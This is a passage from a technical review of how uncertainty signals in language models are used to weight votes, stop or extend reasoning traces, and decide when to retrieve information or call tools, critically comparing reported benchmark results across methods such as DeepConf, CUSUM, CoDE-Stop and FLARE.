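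The gains on general-knowledge questions should be interpreted more cautiously. Mistral 7B's score on TriviaQA rose from 37.0% to 54.4%, but the plain vote was an unusually weak baseline, scoring below a single answer generated without randomness (44.8%). The vote counted answers as the same only if they matched exactly, which may have split support between different wordings of the right answer.

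Neither Razghandi and colleagues, who tested CER, nor Fu and colleagues used CISC as a baseline. The nearest comparison is a P(True) baseline in the CER tests, which on average did worse than plain voting in mathematics for three of the four models. That baseline came from work that predates CISC and its tuned temperature, so the result doesn't show that CER is better than CISC.

### Discarding and stopping weak traces

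An average over a long trace can hide a short stretch where the reasoning goes wrong. DeepConf, the method of Fu and colleagues, uses local averages instead. It starts with the *k* most probable candidates for each token and computes

$$C_t=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_t^{(j)}$$

Despite the minus sign, a high value means high confidence, because when one candidate has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities with very negative logarithms. With two candidates and natural logarithms, an even split gives 0.69 and a 99-to-1 split gives 2.31. DeepConf averages these values over a 2,048-token window that slides along the trace, and uses the lowest average as the trace's score. A variant, tail confidence, averages the values over only the last 2,048 tokens.

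The offline version generates every trace in full, keeps the top 10% or 90% by score, and takes a weighted vote among them. This can improve accuracy but saves no tokens. The online version first generates 16 full traces for each question and uses their scores to set a threshold. It then stops any later trace whose window average falls below the threshold, and stops sampling new traces once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote.

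Fu and colleagues tested five open reasoning models on four mathematics competitions, and three of the models also on graduate-level science questions. With 512 traces, plain voting and voting weighted by lowest window average both averaged 83.0% over these 23 combinations of model and test. Discarding all but the top 10% of traces raised the average to 84.4%.

This gain varied widely between models. Averaged over the four competitions, their results were:

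| Model | Plain vote | Top 10% by lowest window average | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 77.5% | +1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.5% | 81.9% | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 83.0% | 88.2% | +5.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.3% | 92.1% | −0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3% | 93.2% | −0.1 |

DeepConf's best-known result is 99.9% accuracy for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, using tail confidence, compared with 97.0% for plain voting. The difference is less than one of the benchmark's 30 problems. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 runs, but each run drew new traces for the same problems.

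Filtering also sometimes reduced accuracy, as in the example where A was right. Keeping the top 10% of traces, ranked by their lowest window average, reduced accuracy in eight of 20 combinations of model and competition, by up to 4.7 points. Filtering by the average over the whole trace lowered GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 92.9% to 80.3% on HMMT, another competition. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to confidence concentrating on a wrong answer. Keeping the top 90% was safer but raised accuracy by only about 0.2 points on average.

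Across three models and the four competitions, the online version with the strict 10% threshold used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than 512 full traces. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-8B's token use fell from 355 million to 78 million, and its accuracy rose from 86.7% to 92.5%.

### Newer weights

Several methods change how the votes are weighted. *VecCISC* (2026) clusters the traces and has a critic model read the reasoning and rate its confidence in an answer from 0 to 1. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to score a trace from the way its confidence changes over time. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses the winning answer's share of the weighted vote to decide whether to answer at all.

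In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) prompted the model for a provisional answer after each step and measured its entropy. They found that this entropy usually starts high and then drops abruptly. Each trace's score rises when the entropy looks typical of the later, confident phase and falls, though never below zero, when it looks typical of the earlier one. The final score is the trace's weight in the vote. Weighted voting beat plain voting on three models, and the lead grew as they added traces. But the provisional answers require extra tokens, so the method uses more compute than plain voting for the same number of traces.

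Stated confidence can also work as a weight. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on eight classification tasks with 16 samples from GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model. Weighted voting beat plain voting, and confidence scores from 0 to 10 worked better than three verbal levels.

Training also affects how useful the weights are. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models with nearly the same accuracy on a single attempt. The one trained with a reward for informative confidence at each reasoning step gained consistently more from weighted voting than one trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Training may also partly explain why, in the DeepConf results, DeepSeek-8B gained over three times as much from filtering as Qwen3-8B, since DeepSeek-8B is a version of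 Qwen3-8B trained on another model's reasoning.

### Equal compute and stronger models

A simpler method provides part of the same benefit. When Taubenfeld and colleagues used P(True) only to break ties in a plain vote, accuracy rose by 1.3% with five traces and 0.7% with ten, compared with 1.6% and 1.1% for full CISC. The gain from CISC shrank to 0.9% with 30 traces.

DeepConf's token savings have a similar problem, because the baseline always generates all 512 traces. A plain vote can also stop once the traces agree, as adaptive versions of self-consistency already do. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, stopping weak traces reduced the total from 200 million tokens to 140 million, and stopping when the traces agreed reduced it to 66 million. More than half of the saving came from a rule that doesn't need confidence scores.

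*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) compared confidence-based stopping with sampling fewer traces for the same number of tokens, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and 16 traces per problem. On 200 competition problems, at half the full token budget, sampling fewer traces reached 90.0% accuracy and the best stopping rule reached 88.4%. On 300 grade-school problems, all the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 40% to 70% of the full budget.

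DeepConf's score mostly measured length in this test. In ranking right traces above wrong ones for the same competition problem, it had an AUROC of 0.585, compared with 0.715 for ranking shorter traces first. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, DeepConf's AUROC fell to 0.486, about chance. In a longer trace, the window average has more chances to fall, whether or not the reasoning is bad. However, the test used one small model, and only 31 of the competition problems had both right and wrong answers. DeepConf's largest gains were on bigger models and harder problems, where length may matter less.

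A weighted vote also can't pick an answer that no trace reached. On Mallappa's competition problems, the plain vote was right 92.0% of the time, and at least one of the 16 traces was right 92.5% of the time, so even perfect weights could have added only half a percentage point. On the grade-school problems, the corresponding figures were 91.0% and 98.0%, so perfect weights could have added up to seven points.

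Stronger models often leave less room of this kind, which may be why filtering had no effect on average for the two GPT-OSS models. CER likewise gained just 0.4 points on GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that already scored 89.8% by plain voting. The confidence signal doesn't seem to weaken steadily as models get larger. In each of the three model families that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested, the middle-sized model had the highest average WQD. High starting accuracy doesn't explain every case either. On the BRUMO competition, filtering by lowest window average reduced GPT-OSS-120B's score from 86.7% with plain voting to 85.8%. These tests mostly used open models from 2025 or earlier.

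## Stopping, extending or retracing a line of reasoning

A system can also use an uncertainty signal during a single attempt to decide how long the model should keep reasoning. Reasoning models often continue well after they have found the answer. Xu and colleagues, who weighted votes by the entropy of provisional answers, found that often more than 30% of the trace came after the correct answer first appeared.

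Researchers call it early exit when a system ends a trace before the model would. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, describe the form that most early-exit methods share. At each step *t*, the system computes a score *s*ₜ from the question and the trace so far. It often does this by inserting a phrase such as "The final answer is", so that the model gives a trial answer. The system records the model's confidence in that answer, discards the answer and lets the reasoning continue. It may smooth noisy scores into s̃ₜ, and it stops at the first step where the result reaches a threshold λ:

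$$\tau=\min\{t\ge 1:\tilde s_t\ge\lambda\}$$

DEER, the method of *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (2025), stops reasoning at the first trial answer with high enough confidence. Dynasor stops when the trial answers keep agreeing, regardless of confidence.

### Waiting until entropy stays low

A single confident trial answer may reflect only a brief dip in uncertainty, so Xu and colleagues use CUSUM (cumulative sum), a statistical method from the 1950s for detecting a lasting change in a series of measurements. In a simplified version, the designer picks a reference value between typical high and low entropies, say 1.0. At each step, the method subtracts the entropy from the reference value and adds the result to a running sum, which can't fall below zero. Reasoning stops when the sum reaches an alarm level, say 1.2.

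| Step | Entropy | 1.0 − entropy | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 |

Here the model stops at the fifth step. If the entropy had risen back to 1.8 at the fourth step, the sum would have returned to zero. A rule that stops at the first entropy below 0.7 would have ended the trace at the third step.

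The full method replaces the subtraction with a likelihood ratio. From 100 traces on mixed problems, Xu and colleagues estimated how often each entropy value occurs before the drop (*f*₀) and after it (*f*₁). They then elicit a trial answer every 128 tokens, measure its entropy *H*ᵢ and update

$$S_i=\max\left(0,\;S_{i-1}+\log\frac{f_1(H_i)}{f_0(H_i)}\right)$$

The model stops when *S*ᵢ reaches a threshold *h*. They tested this on the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with these average results:

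| Model | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, CUSUM | Tokens, full trace | Tokens, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.0% | 44.4% | 12,169 | 10,281 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74.3% | 73.3% | 17,078 | 16,119 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.7% | 71.5% | 12,196 | 10,838 |

Across the three models, CUSUM used about 10% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.1%. (The 11.1% saving in the paper's abstract is for Qwen3-14B alone.) DEER and Dynasor each saved about 9%, but their accuracy fell further, to 59.8% and 58.7%. The trial answers also take time, so in one test on AIME 2025, CUSUM cut tokens by 19% but running time by 17%.

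CUSUM's advantage over DEER comes mostly from traces in which the entropy rises again after first dropping. These made up 63% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces on AIME 2025. On them, DEER lost 14.6 percentage points of accuracy compared with full-length reasoning, while CUSUM lost 1.5.

CUSUM's mathematical guarantees cover only the timing of its alarms, not whether the answer is right. If the entropy never changes to the low pattern, the expected number of steps before a false alarm is at least *e*ʰ. If it does change, CUSUM's worst-case average delay is close to the shortest possible for that false-alarm limit when *h* is large. The classical proofs assume that the measurements within each phase are independent. Successive steps of a trace are not independent, though related results allow some dependence.

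Xu and colleagues chose *h* by testing values on 100 problems, aiming to save as many tokens as possible without losing accuracy. Their values, from 35 to 125, are far higher than needed just to prevent false alarms, since *e*³⁵ is more than a thousand trillion steps. They wanted a margin because accuracy keeps rising for about 20 steps after the entropy drops. Their formula gives delays of roughly 40 to 95 steps at these thresholds, or 5,000 to 12,000 tokens, which helps explain the modest savings.

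### Giving up on hopeless traces

A rule that stops a trace only when the model is confident saves little on problems the model can't solve, and those traces are often the longest. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-4B's correct traces on AIME averaged about 12,000 tokens and its incorrect ones more than 25,000. Their method, CoDE-Stop, elicits a trial answer whenever the model writes "Wait", a common sign that it is about to reconsider. It ends the trace if the confidence *c*ₖ in the trial answer reaches a threshold that rises to 0.95 by the second step, or if too much instability has built up.

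CoDE-Stop counts step *i* as unstable if 2*c*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ₋₁ is below 0.55. The left side is the confidence the next step would have if the latest change continued. A fall from 0.8 to 0.6 projects to 0.4, so it counts as unstable, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 projects to 0.7 and doesn't. The total at step *k* is

$$D_k=\sum_{i\le k,\ i\ \text{unstable}}\left(1+\ln\frac{T_k}{T_i}\right)$$

where *T*ᵢ is the position of step *i* in tokens. An unstable step at token 1,000 counts as 1 when it occurs and as 3.3 by token 10,000. Hosseini and colleagues give early steps this extra weight because early confidence separated correct from incorrect traces better than late confidence did.

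Many of the traces with high totals were loops. In one, the model wrote "let me check if there" 239 times while rechecking the number 5694. That number was correct, and the model needed only a short calculation to get the final answer from it, so a stuck trace can be close to a solution. CoDE-Stop prompts the model for a final answer when it stops a trace, so the model may still get the right one.

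Hosseini and colleagues tested four models on AIME, GPQA-Diamond, the grade-school set GSM8K and 500 problems from MATH. The averages below include the tokens spent on trial answers:

| Model | Accuracy, full trace | Accuracy, CoDE-Stop | Tokens, full trace | Tokens, CoDE-Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.4% | 76.9% | 8,344 | 5,960 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 78.1% | 7,532 | 4,287 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 66.0% | 63.3% | 7,514 | 5,848 |
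| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 73.2% | 71.3% | 5,729 | 4,622 |

The abstract gives a saving of 25–50%, which matches the average cut in reasoning length when the trial answers are not counted. Total tokens fell by 19% to 43%, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 5.2 points. Compared with DEER, CoDE-Stop used 4% to 9% fewer tokens and was 0.5 to 1.5 points less accurate, so the instability rule adds a fairly small saving to the confidence rule's.

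Wang and colleagues also use two thresholds, but let the developer set them by choosing an acceptable risk. The upper one stops traces that look solved. The lower one stops traces whose confidence isn't rising fast enough, and it increases as the model uses up its token budget *B*:

$$\lambda_-(t)=l+\frac{u-l}{1+e^{-c(\omega_t-sB)}}$$

Here *ω*ₜ is the number of tokens used so far, *l* and *u* are the lowest and highest values of the threshold, *c* sets how steeply the threshold rises, and *s* sets where in the budget the midpoint of that rise falls. With *l* = 0, *u* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5, a trace must have a confidence above 0.45 to continue past half the budget.

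Each threshold has its own kind of error. The upper one can accept a wrong answer. The lower one can give up too soon, and the penalty for this is the share of trial answers, from that point to the end of the budget, that would have been correct. To choose a threshold, the system measures the average error R̂ on *n* calibration questions, adds a correction for the small sample, and requires the total to stay below the developer's limit ε:

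$$\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}\le\varepsilon$$

For a given threshold, the true risk is then at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With 50 calibration questions and δ = 0.1, the correction is 15 percentage points, so a developer who wants a risk of at most 20% needs a threshold with an observed risk below 5%. With 1,000 questions, the correction shrinks to 3 percentage points.

The risk for the upper threshold is the share of all questions on which the system stops confidently with a wrong answer. If 20 of 100 questions cross the threshold and 10 of those answers are wrong, the risk is 10%, even though half of the confident answers are wrong. Wang and colleagues also show that adding the lower threshold can raise the error rate among answered questions if it removes a larger share of the correct traces than of the incorrect ones.

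The guarantee also requires new questions to resemble the calibration questions, and it assumes that risk changes in one direction as the threshold moves. Strictly, the correction applies to one candidate threshold at a time, but the procedure searches over many thresholds and several signals. In tests with Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, using 40 random splits with 50 calibration questions each, the measured risk still stayed below the target with the correction and often exceeded it without the correction.

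The lower threshold is most useful when many questions are too hard. Wang and colleagues mixed questions that Qwen3-8B could and couldn't solve within its budget. With three solvable questions for each unsolvable one, most of the reduction in tokens came from the upper threshold alone. When at least half were unsolvable, many traces ran to the limit because confidence never reached the upper threshold, and adding the lower threshold gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens.

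### Counting expressions of doubt

A trace can also be hopeless because the question leaves out necessary information. Models often write that something is missing and then answer anyway. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) use these remarks as a signal to stop. They collected 102 expressions that suggest missing information, such as "impossible to determine", by comparing traces on grade-school problems with traces on the same problems after removing information. Their method needs only the reasoning text, so it works with any commercial model whose service shows that text.

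The main rule, Maxwise, checks the trace every 250 tokens and divides the number of these expressions so far by the number of tokens so far. It stops the reasoning if this ratio exceeds a threshold, which conformal prediction sets from the highest ratio in each calibration trace. The calibration traces need to come only from well-posed questions. If they and the new trace are exchangeable, the chance of stopping on a well-posed question (the false-stop rate) is guaranteed to be no higher than a level the developer picks, such as 5%. The guarantee doesn't cover how many ill-posed questions the rule catches, or whether the model's answers are correct when the rule doesn't stop it.

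A second rule, Renewal, compares the number of expressions with the number expected from the average gap between them. Because Renewal treats the gaps as independent, its false-stop rate is only approximate.

Xie and colleagues calibrated on GSM8K and tested 12 models on four sets of mathematics questions, each with well-posed and ill-posed versions. They also ran the Maxwise procedure with DEER's confidence score in place of the expressions:

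| Test set | Well-posed, wrongly stopped: expressions | Well-posed, wrongly stopped: confidence | Ill-posed, stopped: expressions | Ill-posed, stopped: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC | 5.4% | 5.1% | 70.9% | 37.3% |
| UMWP | 5.5% | 2.1% | 48.7% | 18.9% |
| MiP | 3.2% | 16.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| MMLU mathematics | 2.6% | 20.2% | 75.3% | 52.6% |

On GSM-MC, which contains problems from GSM8K, the two signals stopped about the same share of well-posed questions. On MiP and MMLU, where traces tend to be longer, the confidence threshold stopped three to four times as many well-posed questions as on GSM-MC. A probe on the activations of Qwen3-14B did worse still, stopping 6% on GSM-MC and about 40% on both MiP and MMLU. Counting expressions saved 41% to 70% of the tokens on ill-posed questions. It caught the fewest ill-posed questions on UMWP, where many traces ended before the first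 check at 250 tokens.

### When a settled answer is wrong

Methods that stop at high confidence assume that a settled answer is probably right, or at least that further reasoning won't fix it. The first part often fails on hard problems. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B worked through AIME 2025 without early exit, it was right 41% of the time, but only 1% of its traces never showed the low-entropy pattern. About 58% of the traces therefore became confident at some point and still ended with a wrong answer. (The breakdown by Xu and colleagues that separates wavering traces implies an accuracy of 62% instead, but the average lengths they report for correct and incorrect traces fit the 41%.)

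Stopping early does little harm if the model would have kept its wrong answer anyway. Stopping with CUSUM shortened incorrect traces from an average of 19,210 tokens to 15,285. On traces that would have ended correctly, it saved 13% of the tokens but lost 4.3% of the correct answers.

The assumption that further reasoning won't help can also be badly wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, CoDE-Stop cut Qwen3-14B's tokens by 63% but lowered its accuracy from 65.2% to 54.2%. Hosseini and colleagues applied every stopping rule to the same recorded traces, so in at least 11% of them the model would have reached the right answer if it had continued. DEER, which stops only on confidence, lost 9.2 points in the same test, so premature confidence probably caused most of CoDE-Stop's loss. In tests by Xu and colleagues with the same model and benchmark, CUSUM lost only 0.3 points but saved only 4.5% of the tokens.

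High confidence late in a trace is especially weak evidence that the answer is correct. Hosseini and colleagues found that average confidence rises over time even in traces that end in a wrong answer, so correct and incorrect traces have much more similar confidence by the late steps.

### Moving thresholds between models and tasks

Thresholds don't transfer directly between models. Xu and colleagues needed *h* = 35 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 125 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. CoDE-Stop's instability limit on AIME was 5.3 for Qwen3-4B and 90.7 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes "Wait" far more often.

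Reusing *h* for a single model on different tasks works better, but not always. Xu and colleagues kept the same *h* for Qwen3-4B-Thinking on two further tasks. On HotpotQA, CUSUM saved 12% of the tokens and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. On questions about what a piece of code would output, it saved 10% and accuracy fell by 4.3 points, from 90.9% to 86.6%.

CoDE-Stop adjusts its instability limit to each benchmark. Hosseini and colleagues tuned the limit on 40 competition problems, then scaled it in proportion to the average number of reasoning steps on each new benchmark. The results were within 1.9 points of those from tuning on each benchmark separately. But the developer has to know that average in advance, and no single average suits a service that receives mixed questions.

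The lower threshold in *Conformal Thinking* has a similar weakness, because its shape depends on how long reasoning usually takes. When Wang and colleagues calibrated it on short traces and tested it on long ones, its risk exceeded the target. The upper threshold was less affected by that change. In tests of transfer between AIME and GPQA-Diamond, the corrected procedure kept the risk below its target, although the guarantee doesn't cover a change of dataset.

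### Spending more on uncertain steps

The same signals can direct extra computation to the steps where the model is unsure. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MUR*, compare each step's uncertainty *m*ₜ, the average negative log-probability of its tokens, with a running average of earlier steps:

$$M_t=0.9\,M_{t-1}+0.1\,m_t,\qquad M_0=0$$

Yan and colleagues call *M*ₜ momentum uncertainty because it changes slowly. With their default setting, the system does extra work on a step if *m*ₜ exceeds *M*ₜ₋₁ by more than 0.105. It may generate several versions of the step and keep the best, or get a critique from another model. Most solutions in their tests had four to six steps, and if uncertainty is constant, the average reaches only 41% of that constant value after five. Early in a trace, the rule therefore works much like a fixed cutoff slightly above 0.1.

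The abstract reports that MUR reduces computation by over 45%, but the comparison is with spending extra effort on every step. With Qwen3-8B choosing among several versions of a step, the averages over three mathematics sets and GPQA-Diamond were:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 43.6% | 2,703 |
| Extra effort at every step | 46.8% | 12,428 |
| MUR | 48.2% | 5,318 |

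MUR used less than half the tokens of the second method but about twice those of plain reasoning. The signal does seem useful for choosing where to spend the extra effort, since choosing the same number of steps at random lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 points across models and methods. The savings were small when the extra effort meant switching on the models' long thinking mode. Compared with leaving that mode on throughout, MUR used about 10% fewer tokens for the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models and 1.4% more for the 8-billion one, while accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.7 points.

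*Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces UnCert-CoT, which checks the model's uncertainty before each new line of code. It uses either the entropy of the line's first token after any indentation or the gap between the two highest token probabilities. If uncertainty is above a threshold, the model writes five short pieces of reasoning, each followed by a candidate line, and the system keeps the line with the highest confidence. Otherwise, the model writes the line directly.

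The headline gain of 6.1% on MHPP, a set of 210 hard Python problems, is relative. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B rose from 24.7% to 26.2%, solving three more problems. In another comparison, Zhu and colleagues report a starting score of 23.3% for the same model. The gain was larger on the easier HumanEval, where the score rose from 48.1% to 56.1%. Always reasoning first had lowered it to 40.8%. The threshold has to be high enough to prevent needless reasoning, and below 0.1 the method did worse than the plain model. Entropy helped at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.3, and the probability gap helped from 0.2 to 0.7. Zhu and colleagues measured only pass rates, so their results don't show how much computation the method saves.

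### Returning to an earlier step

If the model has already made a mistake, more work on the current step may only build on it. Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Guidance, a method from 2024, therefore evaluated the uncertainty of each step and, when it rose sharply, returned to an earlier step that looked reliable. It then added reasoning clues and had the model continue from there.

Later methods use more of the trace's history to decide when and how to intervene. GUARD, from *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), compares the current entropy with a quantile of earlier entropies in the same trace, so it doesn't need one fixed cutoff for all problems. If the entropy spikes at the start of a new step, GUARD tries several continuations and selects one.

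When entropy has stayed high or low for some time, the system in *UPAIR* (2026) also measures how much progress the reasoning is making, and uses both signals to choose an action. The progress measure is especially useful when entropy is low, because entropy can be just as low when a model is repeating itself as when it has finished reasoning.

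## Deciding when to retrieve information or call a tool

A language model needs an outside source, such as a search engine, for facts that it never learned or that have changed since its training, because more reasoning can't supply them. Other tools, such as a program that runs code, can do work that the model does unreliably. But each call takes time and money, and an irrelevant or wrong result can make the answer worse. The system therefore has to choose between answering from memory and using a tool.

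### The threshold

Suppose a wrong answer costs 10, a tool call costs 1, and the tool route leads to a right answer 90% of the time. If the answer from memory has probability *c* of being right, giving it costs 10(1 − *c*) on average. The tool route costs 1 for the call and an average of 1 for its remaining errors, or 2 in total. The system should therefore call the tool when *c* is below 0.8. More generally, if a wrong answer costs *L*, a call costs *k*, and the tool route is right with probability *q*, the system should call when

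$$c < q-\frac{k}{L}$$

If the reported confidence is always 0.15 too high, a system that calls a tool when the reported value is below 0.8 will call only when the true probability is below 0.65. An answer with a 70% chance of being right then gets a reported confidence of 0.85, so the system gives the answer without calling, at an average loss of 3 instead of 2. Raising the threshold to 0.95 corrects this constant error, but no single threshold works if the model is more overconfident on some topics than on others.

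The threshold also depends on *q*. If the tool route is right only 60% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.5. The relevant *q* is the success rate on questions that the system sends to the tool, which tend to be harder than average. Lin and colleagues describe Jia and colleagues' system, which can answer directly, retrieve or decline. The system calibrates its two thresholds together because it retrieves only for questions that the direct route rejected.

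### Two early triggers

*Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2023) introduced FLARE, which decides whether to retrieve documents for each sentence. The model drafts its next sentence, and the system keeps the draft if every token has at least a chosen probability. Otherwise, the system searches with a query based on the draft, and the model rewrites the sentence with the retrieved documents in its prompt. A mistake in the draft could lead to the wrong documents, so FLARE either removes the low-probability tokens from the query or searches with a question about them. If the draft names the wrong university for Joe Biden, for example, the query becomes a question about which university he attended.

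On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts, a GPT-3.5 model's accuracy was 28.2% without retrieval, 39.4% with one search at the start and 51.0% with FLARE. Much of this gain came from the choice of search query. When the system searched at every sentence, using the upcoming sentence as the query instead of the previous one raised accuracy from 39.0% to 48.8%.

The timing of searches seems to matter more on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge. One search at the start lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. Accuracy dropped when FLARE searched for more than half of the sentences. Jiang and colleagues found no significant gain on two other tasks, short conversational replies and open-ended explanations.

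The system of Han and colleagues, the Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent (UALA), makes one decision about the whole answer. Its uncertainty measure depends on the form of that answer. For a single token, such as "yes" or the letter of an option, UALA uses the absolute value of the log-probability, so a probability of 0.8 gives an uncertainty of 0.22. For longer answers, it uses the rescaled entropy described earlier. Disagreement with nine further samples works for both, and Han and colleagues also tested stated confidence. These are their results for ChatGPT on 500 questions from HotpotQA:

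| Method | Accuracy | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step answer from memory | 34.8% | 0 |
| Plain vote among nine answers from memory | 39.4% | 0 |
| Tools for every question | 32.0% | 2,114 |
| UALA with entropy | 38.2% | 403 |
| UALA with disagreement | 39.8% | 1,183 |
| UALA with stated confidence, threshold 0.3 | 37.4% | 69 |
| UALA with stated confidence, threshold 0.9 | 34.4% | 1,109 |

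Both main versions of UALA beat using tools for every question, with far fewer calls, but the plain vote did about as well with no tool calls. Han and colleagues call stated confidence unreliable, and the number of calls did depend heavily on the threshold, rising from 97 at 0.7 to 1,109 at 0.9. At 0.3, though, stated confidence scored within a point of entropy with about a sixth of the calls. The prompt that asked for confidence may have improved the answers, since 69 calls probably covered fewer than 20 questions, too few to easily explain 13 more correct answers.

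Using tools can also be much less accurate than answering from memory. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, LLaMA2-70B scored 64.7% from memory but 30.7% when it used tools for every question. UALA with the single-token measure used tools only for the uncertain questions and scored 56.7%. When it also fell back on the direct answer whenever tool use failed to produce one, it scored 69.8%.

### Simple triggers against complex systems

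Later systems for adaptive retrieval, which search only when the model seems to need it, are more elaborate. DRAGIN uses token probabilities, as FLARE does, but ignores common function words and uses the model's attention weights to write its queries. Rowen checks whether answers agree across languages and models. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared eight such systems with 27 ordinary uncertainty estimators. For each estimator, Llama 3.1 8B first answered from memory, then a small classifier trained on the uncertainty scores decided whether the model should search once and answer again.

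The table gives accuracy on 500 questions from each dataset, with the average number of searches per question in brackets. Questions in the last three datasets require combining facts.

| Dataset | Never search | Always search once | Best simple trigger | Best complex system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 49.6% | 51.2% (0.81) | 49.6% (0.98) |
| SQuAD | 17.6% | 31.2% | 31.8% (0.96) | 29.8% (2.14) |
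| TriviaQA | 63.6% | 61.0% | 66.2% (0.28) | 66.6% (2.06) |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 31.8% | 37.4% | 38.4% (0.98) | 45.6% (2.92) |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 41.0% | 41.4% (0.99) | 43.8% (3.45) |
| MuSiQue | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.4% (0.99) | 14.0% (3.63) |

The simple triggers did about as well on single-fact questions and worse on the others. Small differences mean little here, because the best trigger in the table was chosen from 27 after testing, and a difference of 1.6 points is only eight questions.

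Moskvoretskii and colleagues stress that the triggers need at most two model calls per question, compared with four to six for DRAGIN and 29 to 80 for the versions of Rowen. But always searching needs only one. On four of the six datasets, the five triggers they studied most closely started a search on at least 90% of the questions, so they did almost the same thing as always searching, with about twice as many model calls. The clear success was on TriviaQA, where a trigger based on the highest token entropy scored 65.0% while searching on only 22% of the questions.

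On MuSiQue, the triggers started a search nearly every time, even though a single search didn't help. The model's uncertainty was justified, but with *q* at about 0.10 and the costs in the earlier example, the threshold would be zero, so the system should never make that search.

The complex systems probably do better on multi-fact questions because they search repeatedly, not because they time their searches better. DRAGIN had the highest accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA, but its signal was worse than chance at predicting whether the model could answer from memory, with an AUROC of 0.46. The five main simple triggers had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.68.

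The triggers also transferred fairly well between datasets. A classifier trained on one dataset and applied to another usually lost less than 4% of its accuracy in relative terms, though it tended to search more often. All these results are for one small model from 2024.

### Training the decision

A system can also learn when to call a tool. In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on worked examples and called the results SMARTAgent. GPT-4o wrote the examples from almost 5,000 training questions, which covered mathematics, current facts and vague user requests. It split each question into steps, labelled each step as needing a tool or not, carried out the step and wrote a justification for the choice. The models learned by imitating these examples, without a reward.

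SMARTAgent's training labels reflect what GPT-4o, guided by the source datasets, judged to be hard for language models in general. The 7- and 70-billion-parameter models therefore learned from the same labels, even though they can answer different questions from memory. Zhang and colleagues' survey lists an "internal uncertainty score" as SMARTAgent's signal, but the training uses no such score.

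SMARTAgent made 24% fewer tool calls on average than the same models prompted to use tools at their own discretion. Qian and colleagues report an average performance gain of 37% over the best baseline, including large gains in recovering details missing from users' requests. On questions about current facts, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 56% to 67%, while its calls per question fell from 2.05 to 1.05. In mathematics, Mistral-Small's accuracy fell from 76.0% to 69.8%, below the 72.3% it scored without tools.

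Qian and colleagues also measured tool overuse, the share of all questions that a model can answer alone but uses a tool for anyway. For Llama-3.1-8B, overuse fell from 66% to 38% on grade-school problems. On harder mathematics, SMARTAgent made fewer calls per question, but overuse barely changed, from 35.6% to 35.2%.

Reinforcement learning can use a model's uncertainty, but ordinary rewards may make that uncertainty less informative. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking to choose between answering, calling a tool, asking the user and saying that it can't help. They used GRPO, which generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before training, the model tended to have lower perplexity, or higher confidence, when its decisions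 were right, and the perplexity distributions for right and wrong decisions overlapped by 34.5%. When the reward depended only on whether decisions were right, training raised the overlap to 70.2%, because the model became confident in its wrong decisions too.

Their method, TRUST, adds a weight to the reward. For each group of responses, it subtracts the average perplexity of the right decisions from that of the wrong ones to get a margin *m*, and then computes

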